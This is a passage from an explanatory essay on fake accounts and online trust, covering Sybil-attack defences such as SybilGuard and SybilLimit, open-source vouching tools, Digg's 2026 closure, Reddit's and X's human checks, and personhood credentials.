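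Real evidence can also get someone into trouble when the authorities call it fake. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off the squad. Forensic experts later found no sign that anyone had manipulated the video, which the arresting officer said he had judged with his "naked eye".

The same tactic works against groups. A company that gets 500 genuine complaints can blame bots, and the more outsiders have heard about bots, the more easily they will believe it. Verifying that each complaint came from a different person would rebut the accusation, but the complainants' friends could vouch for only a few of them.

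### Labels and what they leave out

Labelling AI content might direct distrust more precisely. A German study from October 2026 found that most Germans fall for deepfakes and want strict labelling rules, according to heise online's *Studie* (2026). But Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) found that labelling AI content also made unlabelled content nearby seem more authentic.

Some extra trust in unlabelled items is reasonable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-made and a platform correctly labels 60 of them. Of the 940 posts without a label, 40 are AI-made, so the share of fakes among them is about 4% instead of 10%. The extra trust benefits real posters, whereas general warnings harm them. But readers will also trust the 40 unlabelled fakes more, and the makers of those fakes probably tried hardest to hide them. If readers take a missing label as proof that something is real, incomplete labelling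 may help the most determined manipulators.

### Distrust doesn't reliably make people leave

If people used a platform less once they distrusted it, manipulators there would lose some of their audience even if users didn't carefully discount what they read. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 637 people in the United States, in which perceiving misinformation in traditional and social media lowered people's intention to get news from either, and from AI as well. Doubts about one kind of source also put people off the others. People's political ideology and prior trust in the media made no significant difference.

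However, intentions are weak evidence of behaviour. SZ's readers read it more even though they trusted it less. Spam likewise made many Americans trust email less, but most didn't cut back on using it. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content. If such worry usually made people leave social media, most users would have left by now.

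People may stay because they enjoy what they distrust. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the term "AI slop", which refers to low-effort, mass-produced AI content. The posts and comments came from six forums and dated from January 2023 to October 2025. Users complained about merged bodies, misspelt signs, nonsensical plots and cruelty to animals, and they blamed algorithms for spreading this content. Some found it entertaining, and some defended good AI content as different from slop. The sample consists of people who had chosen to discuss slop, so it can't show how common any of these views is.

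Recognising slop doesn't necessarily hurt the people who make it. Li and Banks describe a one-minute video about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one, which got 186.5 million views. Presumably almost nobody thought the cats were real. TikTok's reward programme pays creators mainly for views, so a video's maker earns as much from viewers who don't believe it as from those who do. Platforms offer a "Not interested" button, but Li and Banks cite research suggesting that pressing it often has little effect.

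## Vouching and friend networks as a filter against fake accounts

Readers can trust Süddeutsche Zeitung because they have known it for years. A new forum account has no such record, but people with an established record can vouch for it. Readers who accept only accounts vouched for by someone they trust don't have to recognise bots themselves. Scott Alexander's social filters work partly this way. But bots can vouch for accounts too, and one operator may control hundreds of bots.

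### Why vouching fails among strangers

The term "Sybil attack" dates from 2002, when Douceur, a Microsoft researcher, published a proof in *The Sybil Attack*. The paper considers computers that store files or run calculations for each other with nobody in charge. Each computer needs to know that two apparently separate partners really are separate, or it may leave both copies of a file with the same attacker. It can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests or what other computers tell it. Douceur argued that without the agency, the other two methods fail under any realistic conditions.

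A test has to demand something that one computer couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can take it under any number of names, one after another.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a forum admits anyone three members vouch for. An attacker who gets three accounts in can use them to vouch for any number of others. Requiring five vouches only means he must get five accounts in first. The attack is even easier if members check newcomers at different times, because he can appear as one person to three members on Monday and as another to three others on Tuesday. On a forum with 3,000 honest members, he could get 1,000 identities accepted this way without ever playing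 more than one person at a time.

Vouching would be safe if all participants had nearly equal resources, if they all checked every newcomer at the same time, and if newcomers needed more vouches than there were bad participants in the whole system. A forum with 200 bad accounts would have to require 201 vouches. Douceur thought no large system could meet these conditions, so he saw no practical way to do without a central authority, though the authority may be inconspicuous, such as the organisation that assigns internet addresses. A personhood credential would depend on its issuer in the same way.

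His proof applies to participants who start as strangers and meet only through the network, but people also know each other from work, school and family.

### How a network of friends can limit fakes

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) bases its defence on the ties between fake accounts and real people. It represents accounts as points and trusting friendships as lines, or edges, between them. An attacker can create a million fake accounts and connect them to each other however he likes, but he can connect one to a real person only by winning that person's trust. The number of these connections, called "attack edges", therefore depends on how many people he has fooled, however many accounts he creates.

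A random walk starts at a randomly chosen real person, steps to one of her friends, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. If there are n real people and g attack edges (friendships between a real person and a fake account), a walk of w steps enters the fake part of the network with a probability of at most gw/n. With 1,000 real people, five attack edges and a walk of ten steps, that limit is 5 × 10 / 1,000, or 5%, whether there are 50 fake accounts or 50,000. If the attacker fools people into five more friendships, the limit rises to 10%.

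SybilGuard uses such walks to decide which strangers to accept:

1. Each person's software sets a fixed forwarding rule. Whatever arrives from one friend always goes on to the same other friend, and no two friends share an exit.
2. A stranger who wants to join sends his identity along a route that follows these rules, and everyone on the route registers it.
3. The person checking him has a route of her own. She accepts him if the two routes meet and the person at the meeting point confirms his registration.

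Two real people's routes will very probably meet if they are long enough. A fake's route can reach a real person's route only over an attack edge, unless the real person's route has entered the fake part of the network. The forwarding rules make all routes that cross the same attack edge merge into a single path, which has room for one identity per step. In a network of a million people, routes need about 2,000 steps, so each attack edge lets in at most about 2,000 fakes, no matter how many there are.

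That is still a lot. In 2008, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, replaced the long routes with a large number of short ones and compared only the last friendship that each route crossed. Shorter routes leave less room for fakes and stray into the fake part less often. Each user also limits how many strangers can get in through any one of her routes, so the few that do stray can't admit an unlimited crowd. In simulations with a million real people, this cut the number of fakes accepted per attack edge from almost 2,000 to about ten. Multiplying these rates by the number of attack edges gives:

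| Attack edges | Fakes accepted with SybilGuard | Fakes accepted with SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 200,000 | about 1,000 |
| 500 | about 1 million | about 5,000 |
| 20,000 | no limit | about 200,000 |
| 100,000 | no limit | about 1 million |

The researchers also proved that no defence of this type can do much better, because some fakes will always get in for each attack edge. The method limits the number of fakes without trying to identify them. An attacker has to gain one real person's trust for every ten or so fakes, so the method's effectiveness depends on how hard that trust is to gain.

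### What the method assumes

SybilGuard is designed for strong ties, such as those between colleagues or relatives. Two friends agree on a password outside the network, perhaps by phone. If an attacker fools a user into becoming a friend and then creates a second account, the user still has only one password for the attacker, so the second account doesn't add another link to that user. Each user can have only a limited number of friends, perhaps 30, which limits the damage if someone takes over the user's account. An attacker could still make more real friends, but SybilGuard describes this as "quite difficult to do on a large scale".

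The other main assumption is that real people form one well-connected network, in which a short walk can end up almost anywhere. This was controversial because friendships cluster by town, profession and language. The researchers tested it on data from two social networks, Friendster and LiveJournal, and from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In all three, a walk's starting point had almost no effect on where it was after 10 to 20 steps.

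Good results for a network as a whole can hide problems for people with few connections. *SoK*, a survey of these defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, connects them to community detection, the search for tightly linked groups within a network. A group of fake accounts with few links to the rest of the network looks much like a group of real people with equally few. Members of a small religious community, or newcomers who know nobody, might therefore have trouble getting in. In simulations, SybilGuard rejected a few percent of real people, probably those with few connections, who also have the most trouble getting strangers to listen to them.

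### Facebook users accepted bots as friends

The approach became popular, and by 2011 a tutorial, *Distributed Computing Column 43*, covered seven defences of this kind. In the same year, *The Socialbot Network*, by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, reported an experiment in which 102 automated accounts sent friend requests on Facebook for eight weeks, at most 25 per account per day. The accounts had attractive profile photos and posted random quotations.

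The bots first sent friend requests to 5,053 random users, and 976 (19%) accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of those who had accepted, and 2,079 (59%) said yes, according to The Register (2011). The paper gives 1,921, which doesn't fit its total of 3,055 new friends. The more friends a bot had in common with someone, the more likely that person was to accept, with acceptance rates as high as 80%. Another 331 people sent friend requests to the bots.

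Mutual friends vouched for the bots without knowing it. When someone accepted a friend request from an attractive stranger out of politeness, the fake account looked trustworthy to that person's friends. Accepting a bot also often let it see private information. Before the experiment, the bots could read the email addresses of 2.4% of the people who accepted them, compared with 72% afterwards.

Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 bot accounts, and only because users had flagged them as spam. Boshmaf and colleagues saw no sign that its automated defences had detected an organised campaign. In a pilot study, Facebook had blocked 14 of 15 bots. For the main experiment, the researchers had the bots befriend each other first and post status updates, so that their profiles wouldn't look empty. The software made the bots unfriend each other once they had befriended real users.

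SybilLimit works only if fake accounts have few links to real people relative to their number, and these 102 bots averaged 30 each. At ten fakes admitted per attack edge (a link between a fake account and a real user), their 3,055 friendships could admit about 30,000 fakes, so SybilLimit would not have kept out any of the bots. Fakes on other real networks have averaged around 150 links to real users. Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that using a network like Facebook to detect Sybil attacks is ineffective.

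A fair defense of SybilGuard is that it relies on ties between people who have agreed a password, which are stronger than Facebook friendships. But nobody has a record of whom people would trust with a password, whereas Facebook already has a record of its users' friendships. A platform that wants to use social ties must either rely on the weak ones it can see or ask users to make the effort to record the strong ones.

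The bots of 2011 also won these friends without holding a conversation. AI agents can now hold conversations, and might form closer ties than an accepted friend request. There is little good evidence on agents that maintain relationships for months. The Zurich accounts on r/changemyview were active for four months, but they rarely posted twice in the same thread, so they tested persuasion rather than friendship. Agents still can't meet people in person, though their operators can.

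### Vouching for programmers

Open-source software is a good place to study vouching because its maintainers have recently had to decide which strangers to listen to. Anyone can propose a change to a program by submitting a "pull request", and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to merge it. Writing a plausible change used to take real effort, but a language model can now do it in minutes, and a maintainer still has to read the result.

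Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, examined more than two million pull requests and issues (bug reports and suggestions) from 294 projects. In 2025, submissions rose and the share that maintainers merged fell. The merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than earlier trends predicted, equivalent to merging about 41 of 100 requests instead of 50. A comparison with a forecast can't prove that AI caused the drop, but maintainers' accounts are consistent with that explanation. cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after the valid share had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

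Most of these submissions seem to come from real people, not automated accounts. These people send in AI-written code they may not understand, often to make their profiles look good to employers. A proof of humanity would therefore stop few of the submissions.

In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who started the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch. Posting as mitchellh, he wrote that AI had removed the natural barrier that used to let projects "trust by default". According to the tool's description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms (2026), each project keeps a plain text file of the people it has vouched for. If someone not on the list opens a pull request, the software can close it automatically. A maintainer can reply "vouch" to a person's comment to add them, or "denounce" to block them. Ghostty uses Vouch, which is still described as experimental.

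A vouch means that somebody on the project is willing to look at this person's work. It doesn't establish that the person is human or has only one account, and Vouch lets recognised bots through without a vouch. A vouch is also weak evidence about the person's next piece of code. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) points out that a known contributor may submit heavily AI-assisted work, while a newcomer may have carefully reviewed what an agent wrote, so maintainers also need evidence about the specific change. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, describe a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript. It was written with Anthropic's Claude Code and led more than 80 developers to sign a petition against AI-assisted contributions to the project. The developer who submitted the code sat on the project's steering committee,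 so he would have passed any vouching system.

### Who pays for a bad vouch

Vouch's description mentions no penalty for vouching for the wrong person and leaves all such rules to each project. By default, anyone with permission to sort a project's issues or change its code can vouch. In a later release, mitchellh let projects name who can vouch. A penalty may not be necessary within one project, since maintainers who vouch carelessly have to read the junk themselves.

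It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* describes shared lists as a way for projects to check whether someone is already trusted elsewhere, but sharing also lets one project's mistake affect the others. Suppose 50 projects accept each other's vouches, and each has a 1% chance of vouching for a particular impostor. If their decisions are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one vouches for him, which gets him into all 50. Requiring vouches from two projects cuts this to 9%, but only if the second project decides independently of the first. A project that vouches carelessly also bears only a small part of the resulting harm. Denouncements can spread through shared lists too, so one maintainer's mistake or grudge could shut a real programmer out of dozens of projects.

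Within weeks, a programmer called rosslazer had begun to turn the lists into a public score. His program, described in *Show HN*, collects vouch files from across GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code, and gives more weight to vouches from popular projects. He planned to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. The weighting is necessary because anyone can create a project and vouch for their own fake accounts, as Douceur described, but it also gives attackers a reason to fake popularity.

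Vouching helps least against someone who behaves well for a long time. Yu and colleagues warned in 2006 that fakes can build a good record and then do far more damage than their earlier work was worth. An account called Jia Tan did something like this with XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. It contributed useful work for more than two years, so anyone who vouched for it in 2022 would have described its record accurately. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tired maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 added a backdoor, which an engineer discovered after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual.

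### What it costs newcomers

A programmer nobody knows has to get noticed before anyone will read her code. Depending on the project's settings, she might introduce herself in a discussion and hope that a maintainer replies "vouch". This may be easy for someone who is confident, writes good English and has a few hours to spare. But many people first contribute by fixing one small thing that bothers them, and some of them will skip the fix rather than introduce themselves and wait.

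Projects need newcomers because maintainers mostly start as users, send in a fix or two and gradually take on more. A project that turns newcomers away may have nobody to replace maintainers who leave, which Afroz and colleagues call a sustainability trap. They found that projects often choose defences that take little effort and protect reviewers' time now but make the project less open later. One volunteer organisation told other mentors that it had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years.

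But newcomers were already losing out before anyone installed Vouch. Maintainers described sorting through nonsense to find a handful of pull requests from genuine beginners. They also used to learn about people from their mistakes, because a clumsy patch showed what its author had misunderstood. AI-written code hides this, and one mentor asked, "am I supposed to bond with Claude or Gemini?" A vouching system that gives maintainers time to talk properly with ten newcomers might be kinder than an open system that leaves 500 requests unread. Nobody seems to have measured which approach brings in more long-term contributors.

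Open-source projects have alternatives to vouching. Yang and colleagues studied the written AI rules of 67 open-source projects and communities and sorted them into those that prohibit AI contributions, those that allow them but hold the contributor accountable, and those that apply their usual quality standards. The Linux kernel allows AI-assisted code if it is labelled and a person signs off on it, which makes that person responsible for the code whether or not anyone vouched for them.

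### Invitations

Invitation-only forums check people when they join. On Lobsters, a forum about computing, every new member needs an invitation, and each profile shows who sent it. A moderator who bans a spammer can look up who invited him and check the other members that person invited. The public record makes inviters accountable, whereas Vouch leaves accountability to each project. It also helps with collective detection, since three fake accounts with the same inviter are a much better clue than three unrelated ones.

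Even with a record of who invited whom, a large family of accounts doesn't prove that the account at its head is malicious. The SybilLimit paper raises this objection to a similar idea for computer networks, which assumes that a few malicious users introduced all the fakes, directly or indirectly. An honest user may also have indirectly introduced a huge number of people. If moderators punish inviters for distant descendants, members will stop inviting anyone they don't know very well, but without that punishment an attacker can put a few harmless accounts between himself and his fakes.

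Requiring several vouches spreads the responsibility for admitting someone. Blinkenshell, an online community that admits people its members vouch for, raised the number of vouches required from two to three in June 2014 to make the system fairer and reduce abuse, according to its *Vouch system changes* (2014). By Douceur's reasoning, an attacker must then get one more account in before he can admit as many as he likes. Blinkenshell also abolished a special vouch, counted double, for people a member knew in real life. This vouch was its closest equivalent to SybilGuard's strong ties, but other members presumably could not check whether two people had really met.

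Somebody with no friends on an invitation-only forum can't join, however good their posts would be. This may keep the forum pleasant and free of bots, but it does so by excluding strangers, so the forum never has to judge them. A large platform that did the same would no longer be open to the public.

### Wikipedia's shared notes on AI writing

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, and its volunteers share what they know about suspicious text rather than about people. In March 2026, the English edition banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for copyediting one's own text and some translation. An advice page helps editors find violations by listing signs of AI writing, such as inflating a subject's importance, with real examples from articles and drafts. As of October 2026, the most common signs included leftover formatting code, AI-written edit summaries and disclaimers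 about which sources were available.

A shared list lets a new volunteer benefit from thousands of earlier cases, and editors can update it as models change, but operators can read it too. According to the page, editors shouldn't treat the signs as the problem to be fixed, because removing them may only make AI text harder to detect while invented facts or sources stay in the article. People have also begun to write more like language models, according to the page, so some signs may become less useful even if the models don't change.

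The guide is advice rather than policy, and it involves no vouching. Only the most clear-cut signs justify deleting a page quickly. Wikipedia records every edit under the account or IP address that made it, so others can see who added an AI warning to an article, and they can remove the warning if it's wrong. An editor who wrongly adds a warning loses little, but the writer may have to defend an honest article.

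Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide warns that even heavy users of language models, who are right about 90% of the time, will wrongly tag some pages. As with the verdicts on r/RealOrAI, a larger share of tags will be wrong when AI-written pages are rarer. Someone writing a first article can't answer a wrong tag by pointing to years of edits from before ChatGPT, as an established editor can.

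## Digg, Reddit and X in 2026: open voting, human checks and personhood credentials

A software project that relies on vouching can turn away people nobody knows, but a site that ranks stories by public vote needs strangers to join and vote. Digg tried to run such a site in 2026 and closed it after two months, partly because of bots. Reddit and X, which are far bigger, began asking suspicious accounts to prove that a human was present.

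### Two months of open voting

Digg users post links, and other users vote them up ("digg" them) or down. Kevin Rose founded the site in 2004, and it was very popular for a while. 9to5Mac (2026) attributes its decline to an unpopular update, widespread manipulation and competition from Facebook, so manipulation was a problem for Digg long before language models. Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian later bought it back and opened a public beta on 14 January 2026.

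Digg planned to deal with bots by combining several signs that an account was genuine, and some communities might ask members to prove that they owned the product under discussion. iPhone in Canada's *Digg Makes a Comeback* (2026) also mentions using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else, to check that activity was authentic.

In March, Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, replaced the site with a letter, which 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes at length. As soon as the beta opened, spammers were pointing out that Digg "still carried meaningful Google link authority", so a link from Digg could lift a page in Google's search results. Within hours, AI agents and automated accounts had reached the site. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors'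 products, but Mezzell wrote that none of it was enough, and the company could no longer trust that votes and comments were real.

Digg's staff noticed the bots almost at once but couldn't remove enough of them, so detection lag wasn't the main problem. The spammers who came for the links wanted to influence Google's ranking software. A link can do that even if every human reader ignores it, so readers' scepticism wouldn't have deterred them. Step 4 of the trust-erosion argument, that manipulation becomes less worthwhile once readers discount it, doesn't apply when the target isn't a reader.

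Readers of a voting site also have very little left to rely on if they discount the votes. Someone who distrusts the comments under a news story can still read the story, but Digg used votes to choose which stories people saw.

### How far bots explain the closure

Digg gave another reason for closing. In a post quoted by The Daily Dot, its official X account announced the staff cuts with the words "We just haven't found the right product-market fit yet" and didn't mention bots. Mezzell wrote in his letter that Digg had underestimated the "gravitational pull" of existing platforms, according to disassociated's *AI spam, the latter day internet, force digg.com offline for now* (2026). He called competing with them as an alternative "a race we were never going to win". If he was right, Digg might have failed even without bots.

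Digg had also just laid off much of its staff, which gave it some reason to emphasise an outside attack. The number of banned accounts shows that the attack was large, but to judge the damage we would need to know how many bots got through and how many real people were using the site. One former user, writing on the blog Set Side B, agreed that AI bots had been trying to push content but also complained about Digg's own use of AI, including for summaries and partly automated moderation.

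The two explanations probably reinforced each other. If 5,000 bots join a site with 20,000 real users, they make up 20% of accounts, but on a site with 10 million they would make up 0.05%. An operator with 100 accounts can put anything on the front page if popular stories get 50 votes, but not if they get 20,000. A new platform therefore has a high base rate of bots because it has few people, and the bots give people a reason to stay away. Its users also haven't had time to learn which regulars to trust.

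A platform can stay open despite large numbers of bots. Reddit was removing an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day in March 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). So I think Digg closed because bots arrived when it was already too small to compete, not because of bots alone.

The Set Side B blogger writes that Digg gave no warning and that everyone's posts, comments and votes vanished. In May 2026, Digg returned as an early test version at a new address, di.gg. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reports that Rose plans to move the site back to digg.com when it's ready. The new version collects news about AI, which is a much narrower job than hosting communities where any stranger can post and vote.

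### Reddit's human check

Less than two weeks after Digg closed, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land (2026) dates it to 25 March. He said Reddit would label permitted bots, keep removing spam, and ask some accounts to prove a human was behind them.

Reddit asks accounts to verify that a human runs them only if they show signs of automation, such as unusually fast posting. Huffman said most users would not be prompted. The owner can respond with Face ID, Apple's facial recognition, or with a passkey, a cryptographic login key stored on a phone, computer or security key. Reddit may restrict an account that fails, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

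These methods reveal little about the user. With Face ID, the phone compares the face in front of it with the one its owner registered, and the app receives only the result. Reddit therefore doesn't get a picture or a name, but it also can't tell whether the same face has just approved ten other accounts. And people can unlock many passkeys with a PIN, so a passkey is better evidence that somebody controls a device than that a human is present.

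Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Huffman as saying the aim was to confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Reddit would rather not check identity documents, but age-verification laws may require it to in Britain, Australia and some American states. Its users' anonymity will therefore depend partly on where they live.

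Permitted bots on Reddit carry an "App" label. Their developers register them, and since 31 March the label has appeared on their profiles as well as their posts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The label is useful for honest automation, such as a bot that posts sports scores. Covert operators won't register, and the label may make their unlabelled accounts seem more genuine, as labels on AI content may do for unlabelled content.

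### X's purges and its liveness check

X took longer to adopt a human check and relied more on mass suspensions. Social Media Today reported that its head of product, Nikita Bier, warned in February 2026 that an account would probably be suspended "if a human is not tapping on the screen". In April he said X was suspending 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026), which would be about 300,000 a day. In July, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a single sweep, and Bier said some spammers were using X's AI model, Grok, to write their replies, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. All these figures come from X, which wants advertisers and users to believe it is beating the bots, and they don't show how many of the suspended accounts belonged to people.

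Some of the accounts X suspended did belong to people. In March, users complained that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors" when they had only liked posts, shared them or scrolled. Some said X had rejected their appeals instantly, and others got emails saying their accounts were back when they weren't. Bier said a new spam filter had wrongly flagged real accounts for about 12 hours, and that X had since reinstated 99% of them (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

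Other people may have looked like bots because they were being private. Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale* summarises WIRED's reporting on users who said they had lost accounts they used to follow adult material separately from their main identities. They rarely or never posted from these accounts, and an account that follows hundreds of similar accounts without ever posting may look a lot like a bot.

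In October 2026, X added a way for such people to defend themselves. When its systems detect bot-like activity, X can ask the account holder for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID (Apple's fingerprint check). *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users will soon be able to wave a hand at the camera instead. X says it "may ask" flagged accounts to do this, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026), so being flagged doesn't always lead to a check.

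A liveness check tests whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is physically at the sensor, rather than to a photograph (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*). It doesn't establish who writes the next post, because an operator can pass the check and then let software run the account. In November 2026, Veriff, which sells identity checks, announced a further product that it promises will confirm that the person is engaging "without external influence" (*Presence Verification*, 2026). Veriff profits from doubts about simpler checks, but a living person may indeed be acting on someone else's instructions.

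In November 2025, X also began showing where accounts were based. Some popular pro-Trump accounts turned out to be in other countries, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune, and thousands of followers apparently hadn't worked this out. People may well run these accounts, in which case they would pass any liveness check.

### Checks that begin with suspicion

Reddit and X check only accounts that their systems already suspect, so a bot that avoids suspicion is never checked. The AI commenters on r/changemyview would have been hard to stop this way. Reddit's filters missed 13 of the 34 accounts, and a researcher could have passed the check for the others.

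Such a check may help real people more than it hinders bots. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of them bots. Its detector can flag 60% of bots and 1% of people or, with a lower threshold for suspicion, 80% of bots and 5% of people. Suppose also that 10% of flagged bots pass the human check with their operator's help, and 5% of flagged people fail or refuse it.

| What the platform does | Bots that remain | People who lose access |
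|---|---|---|
| Suspends everyone the strict detector flags | 2,000 | 950 |
| Checks everyone the strict detector flags | 2,300 | about 50 |
| Checks everyone the looser detector flags | 1,400 | about 240 |

With the strict detector, adding the check slightly increases the number of bots, because some pass, but it saves about 900 real people from suspension. The platform can then use a looser detector that flags more accounts. Combined with the check, the looser detector leaves fewer bots than outright suspension did and shuts out only a quarter as many people. Even a perfect check would leave the 1,000 bots that the looser detector doesn't flag.

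These rates are made up, and neither Reddit nor X seems to have published real ones. To calculate them, outsiders would need to know how many accounts each platform had checked, how many had failed, and how many of those belonged to people. X's check was only about two months old in early December.

### How a personhood credential works

The alternative is to ask for proof before anyone is suspicious, and to limit how many accounts each person can verify. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to do this without learning who anyone is. In a simplified version, a woman called Ana would use her credential like this:

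1. Ana goes to an issuer, perhaps a government office or a private organisation, with evidence that a machine can't produce online. She might appear in person or show a passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't given her a credential before.
2. Her phone creates a long secret number, and the issuer signs it cryptographically without seeing it. The signed number is her credential.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a number with the issuer's signature. The forum learns neither the number nor her name.
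4. Her phone also combines the secret number with the forum's address to produce a code, and proves that it did so correctly. The forum always gets the same code from her, so it would notice if she tried to open a second account.
5. On another site, the same secret number produces a different code. The two sites can't match the codes, even with the issuer's help.
6. From time to time, Ana has to renew the credential or prove that she is still its holder, which makes it less useful to a thief or buyer.

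The issuer has to keep a record that Ana has a credential, but it doesn't learn where she uses it. The credential doesn't prevent others from identifying her through what she writes or through ordinary web tracking.

Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, but there can be several issuers. A single worldwide issuer would prevent duplicates more effectively but would have enormous power, so Adler and colleagues prefer several. If a site accepts four issuers and allows one account per credential, one person's credentials can open at most four verified accounts there. An operator who wants 10,000 accounts needs credentials from at least 2,500 people.

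The checks discussed here establish quite different things:

| Check | Is a human present? | Does it limit accounts per person? | Does it reveal a legal name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey or Face ID | Probably, at the time of the check | No | No |
| Selfie video | Yes, unless it's a good fake | Not by itself | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, at enrolment | Yes, for each issuer | No, not to the site |
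| Government ID | Yes, if the document and its holder are genuine | Yes, if the site keeps a record | Yes |

### Why Adler and colleagues expect other defences to fail

Adler and colleagues start from nearly the same premise as the trust-erosion argument. They expect AI accounts to become harder to tell from people and cheaper to run. But they conclude that this makes formal proof more necessary, while the trust-erosion argument is that it makes formal proof less necessary.

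The paper argues that each existing defence relies on something AI is learning to imitate or an operator can buy. CAPTCHAs and behavioural filters look for things machines do badly, and there are fewer and fewer of those. Detectors of AI-written text can't catch bots that only repost what humans have written. Fees exclude poorer people but don't stop an operator whose scheme is profitable enough. AI can fake a selfie with a driving licence, and phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to get in bulk. The paper also warns that AI can increasingly mimic the movements that a live video check asks for, which could undermine X's hand-wave check.

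Personhood credentials rely instead on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, both of which the paper said were beyond it in 2024. The second limit is an assumption that holds only as long as nobody finds an efficient way to solve certain very hard mathematical problems.

Adler and colleagues also predict the platform discount. They write that as AI improves, people and companies may start to mistrust strangers by default, which may hurt some groups more than others. They count this mistrust as one of the harms, whereas the trust-erosion argument relies on it for protection.

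Digg's experience supports pessimism about bot detection, since neither its own tools nor its vendors' were enough. Email is the best counterexample, because spam filters kept up with a huge rise in spam. But email providers had two advantages that a small forum lacks. They had enormous amounts of data, and most spam didn't need to pass for a particular person's conversation.

Some of the paper's authors had a stake in its conclusion. Several worked for companies that build digital credentials, and three, including Adler and Hitzig, worked for OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, which uses a face-scanning device called the Orb to check that someone is a person. Altman therefore stands to gain both from AI that can pass as human and from a way to tell humans from AI. The paper discloses the connection, thanks a Tools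 for Humanity employee for his contributions, and says it doesn't endorse World ID. Reddit has said it is considering World ID.

### What a limit per person adds

A reader can learn from friends and regulars whom to trust, but not how many separate people are behind 1,000 comments. According to Adler and colleagues, bots produced nearly 18 million comments in a 2017 public consultation on American internet rules. Nobody can judge that many strangers by reputation, but a limit on comments per person would have made the count meaningful.

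Credentials also make bans more effective. Today, a spammer who loses an account can open another within minutes. If his account depends on a credential, the site can refuse that credential from then on, and he runs out of replacement credentials after a few bans.

Newcomers may benefit most, because a person who knows no one on a forum could show that she is human as soon as she arrived, without finding a member to vouch for her. That would remove one reason for ignoring her posts, though it wouldn't make anyone want to read them.

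Personhood credentials are also harder to accumulate than friends. The bots that made about 3,000 Facebook friends in 2011 wouldn't have gained any credentials by doing so.

### Honest people, liars and rented credentials

A credential doesn't show that its holder is honest. Huffman, quoted in Social Media Today, describes conversation on Reddit as always real, "or at least, really creative writing". Someone with one verified dating profile can still let an AI agent use it to run a romance scam. Adler and colleagues admit this but argue that a scammer can do less damage with one profile than with hundreds.

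A bot operator might also rent other people's credentials. According to the paper, "authentication farms" are likely to appear if sites let people reuse credentials without limit. Workers would verify one account after another and pass them all to bots, much as people now solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent each. If a site allows only one account per credential, each worker has only one account there to hand over, so the operator needs a new worker for every account.

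This raises his costs, perhaps by a lot. If a throwaway account costs 10 cents, 10,000 of them cost $1,000. If people charge $20 a month to lend a credential, 10,000 credentials cost $200,000 a month. That would probably end most link spam of the kind that hit Digg, but not a fraud that earns $500 per account, and it might not deter a government that wants to influence an election. People will evidently do this sort of work, since Amazon sellers have recruited thousands of real customers to write fake reviews.

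Renewal makes lending less attractive, because the borrower needs the owner's help again every few months. Owners also risk losing their access if the site bans the borrowed account. But an owner who never uses that site loses nothing from a ban and may want the $20.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

The people who most need anonymity may be the least willing to enrol. A dissident has to trust that the cryptography works as promised, and most people can't check that. Even if it works, a hostile government could refuse credentials to its critics or block an issuer it doesn't control. A dishonest site could also pretend that a credential needs renewing and ask for a photo of the user's passport.

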